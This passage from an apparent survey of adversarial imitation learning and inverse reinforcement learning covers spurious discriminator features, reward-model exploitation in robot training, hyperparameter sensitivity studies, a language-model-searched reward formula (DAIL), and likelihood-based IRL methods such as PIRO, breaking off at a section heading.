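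Żołna and colleagues also replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0, as a discriminator would if it had found a perfect spurious feature. The agent still got about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting, because its training memory included the demonstrations and it learned that states like the expert's led to reward. A moderate score on lifting therefore doesn't show that a discriminator has learned anything about the task. With the extra blocks, the agent scored below 5 under the same rule.

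### What the designer has to know

The designer must identify frames that contain no information about the task, but doesn't have to list the spurious features. Early frames work if every episode starts with the task undone, but they don't show spurious differences that appear only later, such as a shadow that falls across the table halfway through the demonstrations. In two tasks, 1 to 20 early frames worked well, and performance gradually declined with more, presumably because the later frames showed the robot doing the task. Frames from a robot moving at random worked equally well, but collecting them requires access to the expert's set-up.

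General regularisers, such as gradient penalties, don't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. The discriminator has to locate the red block, and a network that can do that can also locate the blue and green ones. A strong regulariser may make the problem worse if the spurious feature is easier to learn. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, a common regulariser, and it still failed with the extra blocks.

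General methods also helped. Without augmentation, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell from 180 to 10, so the constraining sets were not enough by themselves. A small discriminator on top of a fixed random network, combined with early stopping, also beat cloning on this task, though it did worse than TRAIL.

### Looking for features that are equally reliable everywhere

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to identify spurious features from variation in the data. Their idea is that a relevant feature should be equally informative wherever the data comes from, whereas a spurious one may be informative in some settings and not in others. A setting might be one demonstrator's recordings. If f is the discriminator's estimate of the log-odds and Lₑ its classification loss in setting e, training minimises

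Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Lₑ(w × f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

Changing w makes the discriminator more or less confident without changing which features it uses. The slope is zero if its confidence is already right for that setting.

Suppose colour identifies the expert 90% of the time in one setting and 60% in another of equal size. It is right 75% of the time overall, so a discriminator that uses only colour learns log-odds of ln 3, or 1.10. The best log-odds would be ln 9, or 2.20, in the first setting (w = 2) and ln 1.5, or 0.41, in the second (w = 0.37). The slope of the loss at w = 1 is therefore nonzero in both settings, so the penalty is above zero. The penalty would be zero for a feature that is right 75% of the time in both settings.

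This only works if the settings differ and the learner keeps them separate. If the two settings in the example are pooled, w = 1 is best for the combined data and the penalty disappears. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say that the penalty doesn't need explicitly labelled settings, which is hard to reconcile with this example. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows more generally that the penalty can fail to exclude spurious features when the settings are very similar. The penalty would probably miss TRAIL's recoloured gripper, because colour separates the expert from the agent equally well in every demonstration.

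The experimental results are mixed. Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit in a two-dimensional navigation task, but the penalty improved the average score in only 16 of the 32 comparisons in their table. On four simulated bodies, it improved all 16 scores, sometimes by a lot. For example, GAIL's score on Ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291 with soft actor-critic. But these tasks had no deliberately added spurious feature, so the penalty may have helped only as a general regulariser. Ovinnikov and Buhmann left images to future work.

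A follow-up paper, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), found that the penalty made no significant difference during adversarial training but did help when a new policy was trained on the finished reward in a changed environment. When the masses of the robot's body parts were altered, a policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 1,880 on Ant with the penalty and 581 without it. On Hopper, the scores were 3,335 with the penalty and 78 without it, but an ordinary smoothness penalty reached 3,383. The best strength for the causal penalty varied between robots, and the researchers chose it separately for each one.

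### The same problem in newer robot systems

Cloning can also be misled by an irrelevant feature if the feature predicts the expert's action, whereas a discriminator can be misled by one that predicts who is acting. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a large robot policy called π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They attribute this to the way researchers assemble large robot datasets from many small collections, each with its own tasks and camera positions. If two collections have nothing in common and each has one task and one viewpoint, the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each collection instead has four tasks and four viewpoints, with every task filmed equally often from every viewpoint,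 their measure of this dependence falls from 1 to 0.33.

A discriminator can also learn the right feature and still give a poor reward. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a table game in which players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, D fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But D only ranged from 0.50 to 0.52, and the agent played passively near the centre. Sohm and colleagues suggest the discriminator may have relied on speed instead, because the expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second and the agent's were almost always at its limit of 1.0. However, the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, which is surprisingly low if it relied on such a large difference. The researchers had also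 paused its training whenever it became too accurate, so the cause remains unclear.

Many robotics researchers now use general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several, then tested the policies on a real arm. The table gives percentages of 120 trials.

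| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened another |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer's rewards made the robot succeed more often, but it also nearly tripled how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. In simulation, Robometer had given the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all its attempts 0.32. Training favours behaviour that scores above the policy's average, so both outcomes became more common. The robot can exploit this scoring error by opening the wrong drawer, whereas it could not change the colour of its gripper in TRAIL.

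Luo and colleagues suggest checking for this before training. For the drawer task, they check whether wrong-object failures score above the average of all the starting policy's attempts. Where a wrong-object attempt mainly replaces a correct one, as in their stacking task, they compare the failures' scores with those of successes. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. Their fix, shown in the last row, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, renders the video again and scores that version. This requires a simulator during training, but no one has to label attempts.

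Instructions can also help when learning a reward from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick which of 19 numbers describing a scene mattered for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". It then penalised the learned reward for changing when noise was added to any of the other numbers. This method needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations on average than one that only gave the reward network the instruction as an extra input. On demonstrations from a real arm, the gap between the trajectories it chose and the best available was also 45% smaller.

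The language model does part of the designer's job by marking which numbers are relevant, and it makes mistakes. About a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant when the instructions were clear, and nearly half were when the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away". These errors did less harm with the penalty than with deleting the numbers marked irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues tested the penalty on positions and orientations, which come as separate numbers. A camera image has no separate inputs for the laptop and the table, so a mask could not simply switch one of them off.

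## Half a million training runs: sensitivity to settings and to the source of demonstrations

TRAIL's success with the extra blocks depended on data augmentation, which is not part of the method's central idea. Results like this make it hard to tell whether a new imitation method is better than an old one or just has better settings. To separate these explanations, Orsini and colleagues wrote one program that could run many published forms of adversarial imitation and trained over 500,000 agents with it.

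### One program with more than fifty settings

The settings included four reinforcement learning algorithms, four formulas for turning D into a reward, seven ways of regularising the discriminator, and the sizes and learning rates of the networks. (A learning rate controls how far each training step changes a network.) Five of the ten tasks used the familiar simulated bodies, from Hopper to Humanoid. The other five came from three activities for a simulated five-fingered hand, which had to open a door, hammer in a nail or turn a pen to a target angle. Trained agents demonstrated all three, and people also demonstrated the door and the hammer, which counted as separate tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, keeping only one step in twenty.

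For each task, Orsini and colleagues first drew about 12,000 random combinations of settings. They then removed the clearly worse options, such as very high and very low discount factors, and drew about 25,000 more. The table gives scores at the end of training, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. A 90th percentile of 0.18 means nine combinations in ten scored below 0.18.

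| Task | First search, 90th percentile | 95th | 99th | Second search, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Walker2d | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

All of these combinations came from ranges the researchers considered reasonable. On Hopper, one combination in ten roughly matched the expert, but on Humanoid fewer than one in a hundred did. Removing the bad options helped a great deal. Much of the sensitivity therefore comes from a few settings that are easy to get wrong.

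To compare options, such as two reward formulas, Orsini and colleagues took the 95th percentile of the scores from all the runs that used each option. Someone who tries 13 random combinations has about an even chance of finding one above that level, because the chance that all 13 fall short is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. The measure therefore estimates what an option can achieve after modest tuning. Each score is an average over the whole of training, so the measure also favours settings that lead to fast learning.

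### What made the most difference

Rescaling the inputs had one of the largest effects. A joint angle might vary between −1 and 1 while a speed varies between −10 and 10, so programmers often rescale every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling often mattered much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped a lot on some tasks and hurt a lot on others, and there was no general rule for when to use it or whether to calculate the mean and standard deviation from the demonstrations or from the agent's own experience.

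The three algorithms that reuse stored experience performed about equally well, and all needed much less interaction with the environment than PPO. Starting from a behavioural clone helped very little on most tasks. The discriminator and the value network were still untrained at first, and learning from them quickly made the cloned policy worse.

Regularising the discriminator mattered mainly on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without it on the four easier bodies. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training.

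### Settings that depend on each other

Without a regulariser that acts inside the discriminator network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, and the best rate for the policy was 100 to 300 times higher. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning is itself a form of regularisation, which makes sense if the usual problem is that the discriminator becomes too accurate too soon. With spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty, the discriminator's learning rate mattered much less.

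This interaction can easily mislead a researcher who varies one setting at a time. Suppose the researcher compares spectral normalisation with no regulariser, keeping the discriminator's learning rate fixed at 0.0001. Spectral normalisation will probably do much better and look essential, but much of its advantage would disappear at a lower learning rate. Something like this may have happened in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need*, which used a single configuration and concluded that adversarial imitation with stored experience needs a gradient penalty. Orsini and colleagues did very well without one on the same four bodies.

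AIRL's discriminator is another example. Its formula contains the current policy's action probabilities. Including them significantly lowered scores, mainly because they worked badly with SAC, which learns from stored experience. A researcher who tested AIRL only with SAC might wrongly blame the reward for the low scores.

Someone who only needs a working policy may not have to tune every setting for each task. Orsini and colleagues chose the value of each setting that worked best across all the tasks and used these values everywhere, adjusting only the input rescaling and the discriminator's learning rate. This recipe performed well on most tasks, but they found it by measuring performance with each task's true reward.

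### Human demonstrations change the ranking

AIRL's reward formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and GAIL's with human demonstrations. Human demonstrations also called for smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation, which suggests that it is easier to overfit to a person's habits than to a trained agent's. With human data, the discriminator even did better when it used only states and not the expert's actions.

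To explain the change in ranking, Orsini and colleagues looked at the distance between occupancy measures that each formula minimises. In the table, "KL" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and FAIRL is another adversarial method. Chirra and colleagues start from the same four formulas, with ℓ = ln D − ln(1 − D).

| Reward formula | Distance it minimises | Reward at D = 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
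| GAIL: −ln(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| AIRL: ℓ | KL from policy to expert | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| FAIRL: −ℓ exp(ℓ) | KL from expert to policy | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |
| ln D | A divergence with no common name | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |

These matches assume a perfect discriminator and episodes of equal length. FAIRL did much worse than the others in the first search, plausibly because of its exponential term. Capping the size of the rewards helped it significantly.

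The KL divergence from policy to expert is

Σ (policy's share) × ln(policy's share / expert's share),

where each share is the fraction of time spent in a state. Suppose the policy spends 10% of its time in states where the expert spends 0.001%. Those states add 0.1 × ln 10,000, or 0.92, to the divergence. If the expert never visits them, they add infinity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each share with the average of the two. A share can be at most twice that average, so the logarithm never exceeds ln 2. The same states then add at most ½ × 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.035, even if the expert never goes there.

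A bounded penalty is useful if some mismatch is unavoidable, as it was here. The human demonstrators stopped when they thought they had finished, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. If a person opened the door in 120 steps, the demonstrations contain nothing like the agent's last 80. AIRL's formula can give those steps a large negative reward, whereas GAIL's gives them a reward close to zero. People also sometimes paused to think, which is hard to reproduce with a policy that depends only on the current state.

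This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is based on two tasks, and the experiments did not isolate boundedness from the other differences between the formulas. GAIL's usual bias towards long episodes can't be the explanation, because the agent's episodes all had the same length.

On the hammer task, human demonstrations were much harder to learn from than machine ones. In the second search, the 95th-percentile score, converted back to the task's own reward, was about 16,200 with machine demonstrations and 3,600 with human ones. But the best run with human data scored about 18,300, nearly as much as the best with machine data and six times the human demonstrators' average of 3,071. Failed demonstrations probably lowered that average, but a method meant to copy people still shouldn't score six times as high as they did. Selecting the best of about 25,000 runs by true reward can favor an agent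 that succeeded partly by luck.

Human demonstrations are sometimes easier to learn from than machine-generated ones. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a robot model fine-tuned on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time across three sets of tasks, but only 56.7% of the time when fine-tuned on the same number of synthetic demonstrations, even though these were all successful. This was supervised learning, not adversarial imitation, but it again shows that a result from one source of demonstrations may not hold for another.

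### Choosing settings without a reward

Researchers usually choose the settings of an imitation method by training many agents and keeping the settings whose agents score best on the true reward. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) mainly criticizes this practice. If the true reward were available, it would be simpler to train on it directly. In most real uses of imitation it isn't, so nobody can tune the method this way, and the published scores may be unattainable.

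Hussenot and colleagues looked for a substitute. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks, using behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and a third method, PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to the expert's states and actions. They then simulated the choices of a researcher who tries 25 random combinations of settings and picks the best one without seeing the true reward. They tested four ways of picking:

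- The action error is the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the expert's in the states from the demonstrations.
- The state distance compares the states the agent visits with those the expert visited. It is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one set of points would have to move to turn into the other.
- The distillation error is the measure of unfamiliarity that RED uses as a reward.
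- The learned return is the total reward the agent earns from its own learned reward function.

The state distance worked best for all three methods. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose both the method and its settings, the resulting policies scored about as well as the demonstrator on both the walking and hand tasks. This is encouraging because the state distance requires only the demonstrations and some practice in the environment. On the hand tasks, though, each individual method did much worse than with settings chosen using the true reward.

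The distillation error was a good guide on the walking tasks but a poor one on the hand tasks. The learned return was usually a worse guide than the action error. This isn't surprising for adversarial imitation, because a policy that imitates the expert perfectly earns 0.69 per step from GAIL's reward, while a worse policy with a poorly trained discriminator may earn more. Comparing their total rewards is therefore a poor way to judge which policy is better.

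Choosing between methods by their action error also favours behavioural cloning, which minimises exactly that error. Cloning tended to have the lowest action error even when another method performed better.

Another option is to tune the method on a task whose reward is known, then use the same settings on the new task. The table shows the results when Hussenot and colleagues tuned the settings on Hopper. All scores are relative to the expert's.

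| Task | Cloning, tuned on this task | Cloning, tuned on Hopper | Adversarial, tuned on this task | Adversarial, tuned on Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Door | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Hammer | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.13 |

With settings tuned on each task, adversarial imitation beats cloning on most of these tasks, but with Hopper's settings it loses on five of the six. Hopper was the worst of the nine tasks to take settings from. With settings from a harder hand task, in which the hand moves an object to a target, adversarial imitation scored at least 0.8 on every walking body except Ant (0.63) and Humanoid (0.07). Tuning on several tasks at once helped, but choosing settings by state distance on the new task still worked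 better on average.

All the demonstrations in these experiments came from trained agents. The state distance may be a less reliable guide with human demonstrators, for the same reason AIRL's formula may have struggled with them. If the agent can't match the person's timing, the policy whose states are closest to the person's may not be the one that best completes the task.

### Held-out error on a real robot

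Action error remains tempting because it can be calculated without running the robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) checked it against 930 trials in which a real robot arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He used supervised imitation to train four types of policy on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, then measured their action errors on 25 held-out demonstrations.

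Within each type of policy, lower prediction error went with more success, but only because both improved with more data. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would succeed more often. Across types, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success, and the type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. The reversal is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies on longer predictions than others. But two types scored over the same number of steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, yet succeeded 38% and 73% of the time.

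The main cause was that some arms never moved. The policy with the lowest error stayed in its starting position in 96% of its trials. Human demonstrations often begin with a short wait, so a policy can learn to wait in the starting position, and nothing then changes to make it stop. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the problem, because the person always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the initial wait out of the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, although the held-out error did not indicate such an improvement.

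*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) had already given a similar warning. Cowling cites its finding that the version of a policy with the lowest held-out loss can perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version. The state distance might reveal an arm that never moves, since its states would be very different from those in a completed demonstration, but measuring it requires running the robot.

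### Small tests for specific faults

Freire and colleagues designed DERAIL to isolate individual faults, which a low score on Humanoid doesn't reveal. Each task tests one ability and is simple enough to run quickly. Two of the tasks are the tests of early endings described above. The team ran each algorithm 15 times per task with mostly default settings, and compared three implementations of GAIL and two of AIRL.

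| Task | What the agent has to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Risky path | Take a safe route, or a shortcut with an even chance of disaster | The 2008 maximum entropy method did badly and the 2010 correction did well |
| Noisy inputs | Reach the centre of a grid, given its position and 20 random numbers | One version of GAIL did much worse than the other two |
| Parabola | Follow a curve | One version of AIRL nearly matched the expert, and the other did worse than random |
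| Largest sum | Decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger total | Cloning matched the expert, but most other methods did not |
| Sorting | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | Cloning failed completely |
| New start | Begin in a place the expert never visited | Rewards for state-action pairs did worse than random |

As in the tests of early endings, the parabola result depended on which implementation of the algorithm the researchers used. Freire and colleagues didn't tune the settings, so some of the gap between the two versions of AIRL may come from the defaults rather than the code, though this matters little to someone who also uses the defaults.

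The new-start test shows how a reward tied to actions can fail. The expert starts at the top of a small branching tree and goes right twice to reach the best outcome, worth 2. The agent starts one step down the left branch, where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth −1. A learner that has only seen the expert go right tends to reward going right, which is wrong here. State-only rewards avoid this mistake but still perform close to random, because the demonstrations contain no information about this part of the tree. The methods that learn from comparisons between the agent's own attempts solve the test easily.

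Those methods had a different weakness. On a task that rewarded only one exact sequence of ten choices, they often failed to find the sequence, so they could not learn from the comparisons that it was good. Freire and colleagues tried making the agent act at random 10% of the time while it collected attempts for comparison. Scores then rose or stayed about the same on every task.

The tests are less useful for ranking whole methods. Cloning did well on several of them, but Freire and colleagues gave each learner 500,000 steps of expert data, as many as it had steps of practice, and few real projects have close to that much expert data.

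### A reward formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better reward formula by fully training a policy with each candidate, then scoring the candidate by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. This score does not require the true reward, and it is close to the measure that Hussenot and colleagues recommended for choosing settings.

It is impractical to calculate how a small change in the formula would affect the result of a whole training run, so they used an evolutionary search. It began with the four formulas in the table above. In each of ten rounds, the program picked 20 random pairs of formulas and gave their code and scores to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new formula for each pair. The program trained 16 policies with each new formula on the miniature Space Invaders game, then kept the ten best formulas for the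 next round. Testing all 200 new formulas took three hours.

The winner, which they call DAIL, was

r = ½ × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

The sigmoid of ℓ is just D, and the rest simplifies too, so the formula is equivalent to

r = D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²).

DAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.25 when D is ½. It differs from GAIL's mainly at low values of D. Chirra and colleagues found that many of the policy's actions had a D between 0.27 and 0.5, and that values near 0.12 were typical of almost random play. At D = 0.12, GAIL's reward is 18% of its reward for matching the expert, whereas DAIL's is less than 1%. They argue that GAIL's rewards for poor play make learning noisier. In games that end when the player dies, a smaller reward for poor play should also weaken the incentive to survive without imitating the expert, though they did not test this separately.

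On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL. It did clearly better than the four original formulas on two other miniature games. On five simulated bodies, its average score was significantly higher than theirs, although AIRL had a slightly higher median and beat it on Reacher. DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A second search produced similarly shaped formulas, and a search on miniature Breakout found the same formula multiplied by two.

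DAIL's gain looks smaller when compared with other standard divergences. The formula for the squared Hellinger distance, √(D/(1 − D)) − 1, averaged 1.02 on the five bodies, against 1.00 for DAIL, but scored about zero on the two games. This formula gives a negative reward whenever D is below ½. Chirra and colleagues blame negative rewards for AIRL's poor results on the games, because such rewards encourage the agent to end the episode early. Much of DAIL's advantage over some formulas may therefore come from its reward never being negative.

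The most direct test of sensitivity used five ways of regularising the discriminator, with settings from Orsini and colleagues. The table gives average scores on three miniature games, including the game used for the search.

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

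DAIL won three of the five comparisons, and its scores varied less than GAIL's, but it was still sensitive to the regulariser. On Asterix, one of the three games, its score ranged from 0.12 with the entropy bonus to 1.33 with weight decay. GAIL's worst result came with spectral normalisation, the regulariser that had done best overall on Orsini and colleagues' robots.

Methods without a discriminator can be just as fragile. Chirra and colleagues also ran the official version of IQ-Learn on four of the simulated bodies, with four runs each. It scored between −0.32 and 0.03, no better than a random policy, while DAIL scored at least 0.88 on all four. But in its own paper, IQ-Learn had matched or nearly matched the expert on three Atari games.

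All of DAIL's demonstrations came from trained agents. Switching to human demonstrations had reversed the ranking of GAIL's and AIRL's formulas, and nobody has yet checked whether DAIL would still lead with human demonstrations.

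## Training by likelihood instead of a contest: the PIRO algorithm

Part of the sensitivity in adversarial imitation comes from training two networks against each other. In some games this process never settles, even though every move helps the player who makes it.

### A game that spirals outwards

The simplest example uses two numbers, x and y. One player changes x to lower the product xy, and the other changes y to raise it. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by moving alone, so that is where the game should end. If both take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

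new x = x − 0.1y and new y = y + 0.1x.

Squaring these and adding them shows that x² + y² grows by exactly 1% per step. The distance from the solution therefore grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large. The players spiral outward. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general result that simultaneous play in games of this type diverges for any fixed step size. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that if the players take turns instead, the spiral stops growing, but they keep circling and never reach the solution.

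Adversarial imitation resembles this game only loosely. GAIL's networks take turns, which rules out the runaway growth in the example. Any fixed policy also has a single best discriminator, whereas the player who controls y can always gain by moving further in one direction. This difference should damp the circling, but GAIL's scores still oscillate in practice.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, found a different cause of unstable training. Once the policy matches the expert, the reward is flat, so only the entropy bonus still changes the policy, making it more random than the expert. Training therefore can't settle at perfect imitation. This can't explain unstable training in most of Ho and Ermon's experiments, which set the entropy bonus to zero on every task but Reacher. Luo and colleagues designed a correction that, among other things, pulls D towards ½. It reduced the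 oscillations on five simulated bodies, though they proved stability only for a simplified version with one step per episode. Two-player training also remains a problem outside imitation learning, and *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) describes the standard method as often failing to converge.

### Making the policy follow from the reward

Random Expert Distillation avoided the contest by fixing the reward before the policy started to learn. Maximum-likelihood IRL keeps learning the reward but stops treating the policy as an opponent. Any reward r_θ, where θ stands for the weights of the reward network, has exactly one policy π_θ that maximises value plus entropy, and it follows the Boltzmann formula. The learner looks for the θ under which that policy makes the expert's actions most likely:

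L(θ) = average over the expert's trajectories of Σ γᵗ ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ).

The taxi model's weights also came from maximising a likelihood. Behavioural cloning does the same, but it can produce any policy its network can represent, while this method can only produce a policy that is optimal for some reward.

A small change to the xy game shows why this helps. Add ½x² to the score, as a stand-in for the entropy bonus, and let the first player finish before the second one moves. The best x is now −y, so a step of 0.1 takes y to 0.9y. It shrinks by a tenth each round and the circling disappears. (The added term alone would turn the outward spiral into an inward one.)

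The objective itself is not new. L(θ) equals the expert's value minus the highest value plus entropy that any policy can reach, which is what Ho and Ermon maximised, without their penalty ψ. Its gradient is

the expert's average of Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) − the average of the same sum under π_θ,

where ∇r_θ lists how much the reward would change with each weight of the network. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is just the features, and the formula becomes the taxi model's comparison of feature totals.

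Computing π_θ exactly would mean solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every change in the reward. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replaced this with a single loop:

1. Estimate the soft values Q of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Update the policy with the Boltzmann formula for those values.
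3. Pick one expert trajectory and record one from the new policy.
4. Move θ in the direction of the difference between their sums Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ.

The fourth step is slightly wrong because the gradient requires trajectories from π_θ, but the current policy is only partly trained. The error stays small if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Zeng and colleagues proved that with suitable step sizes, the policy's error and the squared gradient both shrink in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. With a neural-network reward, the loop might stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantee to the global optimum, but only for very wide networks.

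### IQ-Learn's reward and the swapped wires

IQ-Learn goes further and stores the reward and the policy in one network of soft Q-values. Its objective has a single peak if Q can be any function. The method came close to expert play on three Atari games. With one demonstration per task, *IQ-Learn* reports near-expert scores on five simulated bodies, including 5,227 on Humanoid, where the expert scored 5,313 and GAIL 233. Other researchers have struggled to match these results. Zeng and colleagues found the training unstable and used the published scores for Ant and Humanoid. This may be because continuous actions require a separate policy network, so two networks are again adjusting to each other.

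On Hopper, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But this was measured in the same environment where IQ-Learn had learned them. In other environments, the formula r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) can give incorrect rewards, even if the network is perfect.

The earlier example with three states shows how. In S, button a leads to A and button b to B. Returning to S earns +1 from A and −1 from B, so V(A) is 2 higher than V(B). With γ = 0.9, the Q-value of pressing a is 0.9V(A), and the formula correctly gives a reward of 0.9V(A) − 0.9V(A) = 0. If someone then swaps the wires, a leads to B and b to A. The network still returns the old Q-values, so the formula gives 0.9V(A) − 0.9V(B) = 1.8 for pressing a and −1.8 for pressing b. The bonus of 1.8 outweighs the loss of 1 on the way back, so a new agent keeps pressing a, which is now the wrong button.

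Q contains a prediction of where each action leads, and that prediction is now out of date. *IQ-Learn* suggests training a separate reward model from the finished network, which would prevent this error but would not remove shaping.

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer on the Ant with disabled legs. A policy trained on IQ-Learn's reward scored −1, one trained on their own state-only reward scored 188, and one trained on the true reward scored 320. They list AIRL at 130.3, the same figure Fu and colleagues had published, so that score may not come from a new run.

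### A surrogate for the likelihood

Zeng and colleagues' loop improves the likelihood over many rounds, but any single step may lower it. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) wanted a guarantee for every step. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, they applied the approach of trust region policy optimisation, which GAIL had used to limit each change to the policy, to the reward.

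The hard part of L(θ) is that the best policy changes whenever the reward does. Their surrogate objective holds the policy fixed at π_old, the best policy for the previous reward:

surrogate(θ) = the expert's value under r_θ − (value + entropy) of π_old under r_θ.

At the old reward, the surrogate has the same value and slope as L(θ). Elsewhere it overestimates L(θ), because it compares the expert with a policy that has not adapted to the new reward.

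Suppose a task is a single choice between two buttons, left and right, and the expert presses right 90% of the time. Let d be the reward for right minus the reward for left, with d = 0 at the start.

| d | Best policy presses right | True log-likelihood | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| 2.2 | 90% | −0.33 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Almost always | −1.00 | 3.31 |

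The true likelihood peaks at d = 2.2, where the policy matches the expert. The surrogate keeps rising beyond that point, and a learner that followed it to d = 10 would end with a worse reward than it started with.

Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. If ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, they prove that

L(new θ) ≥ surrogate(new θ) − Cε,

where, for |A| available actions and rewards no larger than R in size,

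C = 2|A|/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)|A|R + (2 + γ − γ²)|A| ln |A|]/(1 − γ)⁴.

Each iteration computes the best policy for the current reward, then chooses the θ that maximizes the right-hand side. Leaving the reward unchanged makes the right-hand side equal to the current likelihood, so its maximum can't be lower than that, and the likelihood never falls.

The proof assumes that the learner computes each best policy exactly and has a finite number of actions. A more serious weakness is the size of C. The discounted visits of the expert and of π_old each add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing rewards by at most ε can raise the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is at least 2|A|ε/(1 − γ)², which is larger whenever there is a choice of actions. The right-hand side is therefore always highest when the reward does not change. By this arithmetic, the procedure stalls wherever it starts, not only at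 the local maxima that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee that the likelihood never falls then holds only because the reward stays the same.

Their own test is consistent with this. On Cartpole with γ = 0.9, the constant C is about 111,374, while the surrogate can gain at most 20ε. The version with this constant finished with a score of 19, roughly what random play achieves, whereas a version with an adjustable constant scored 314.

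### The algorithm that people can run

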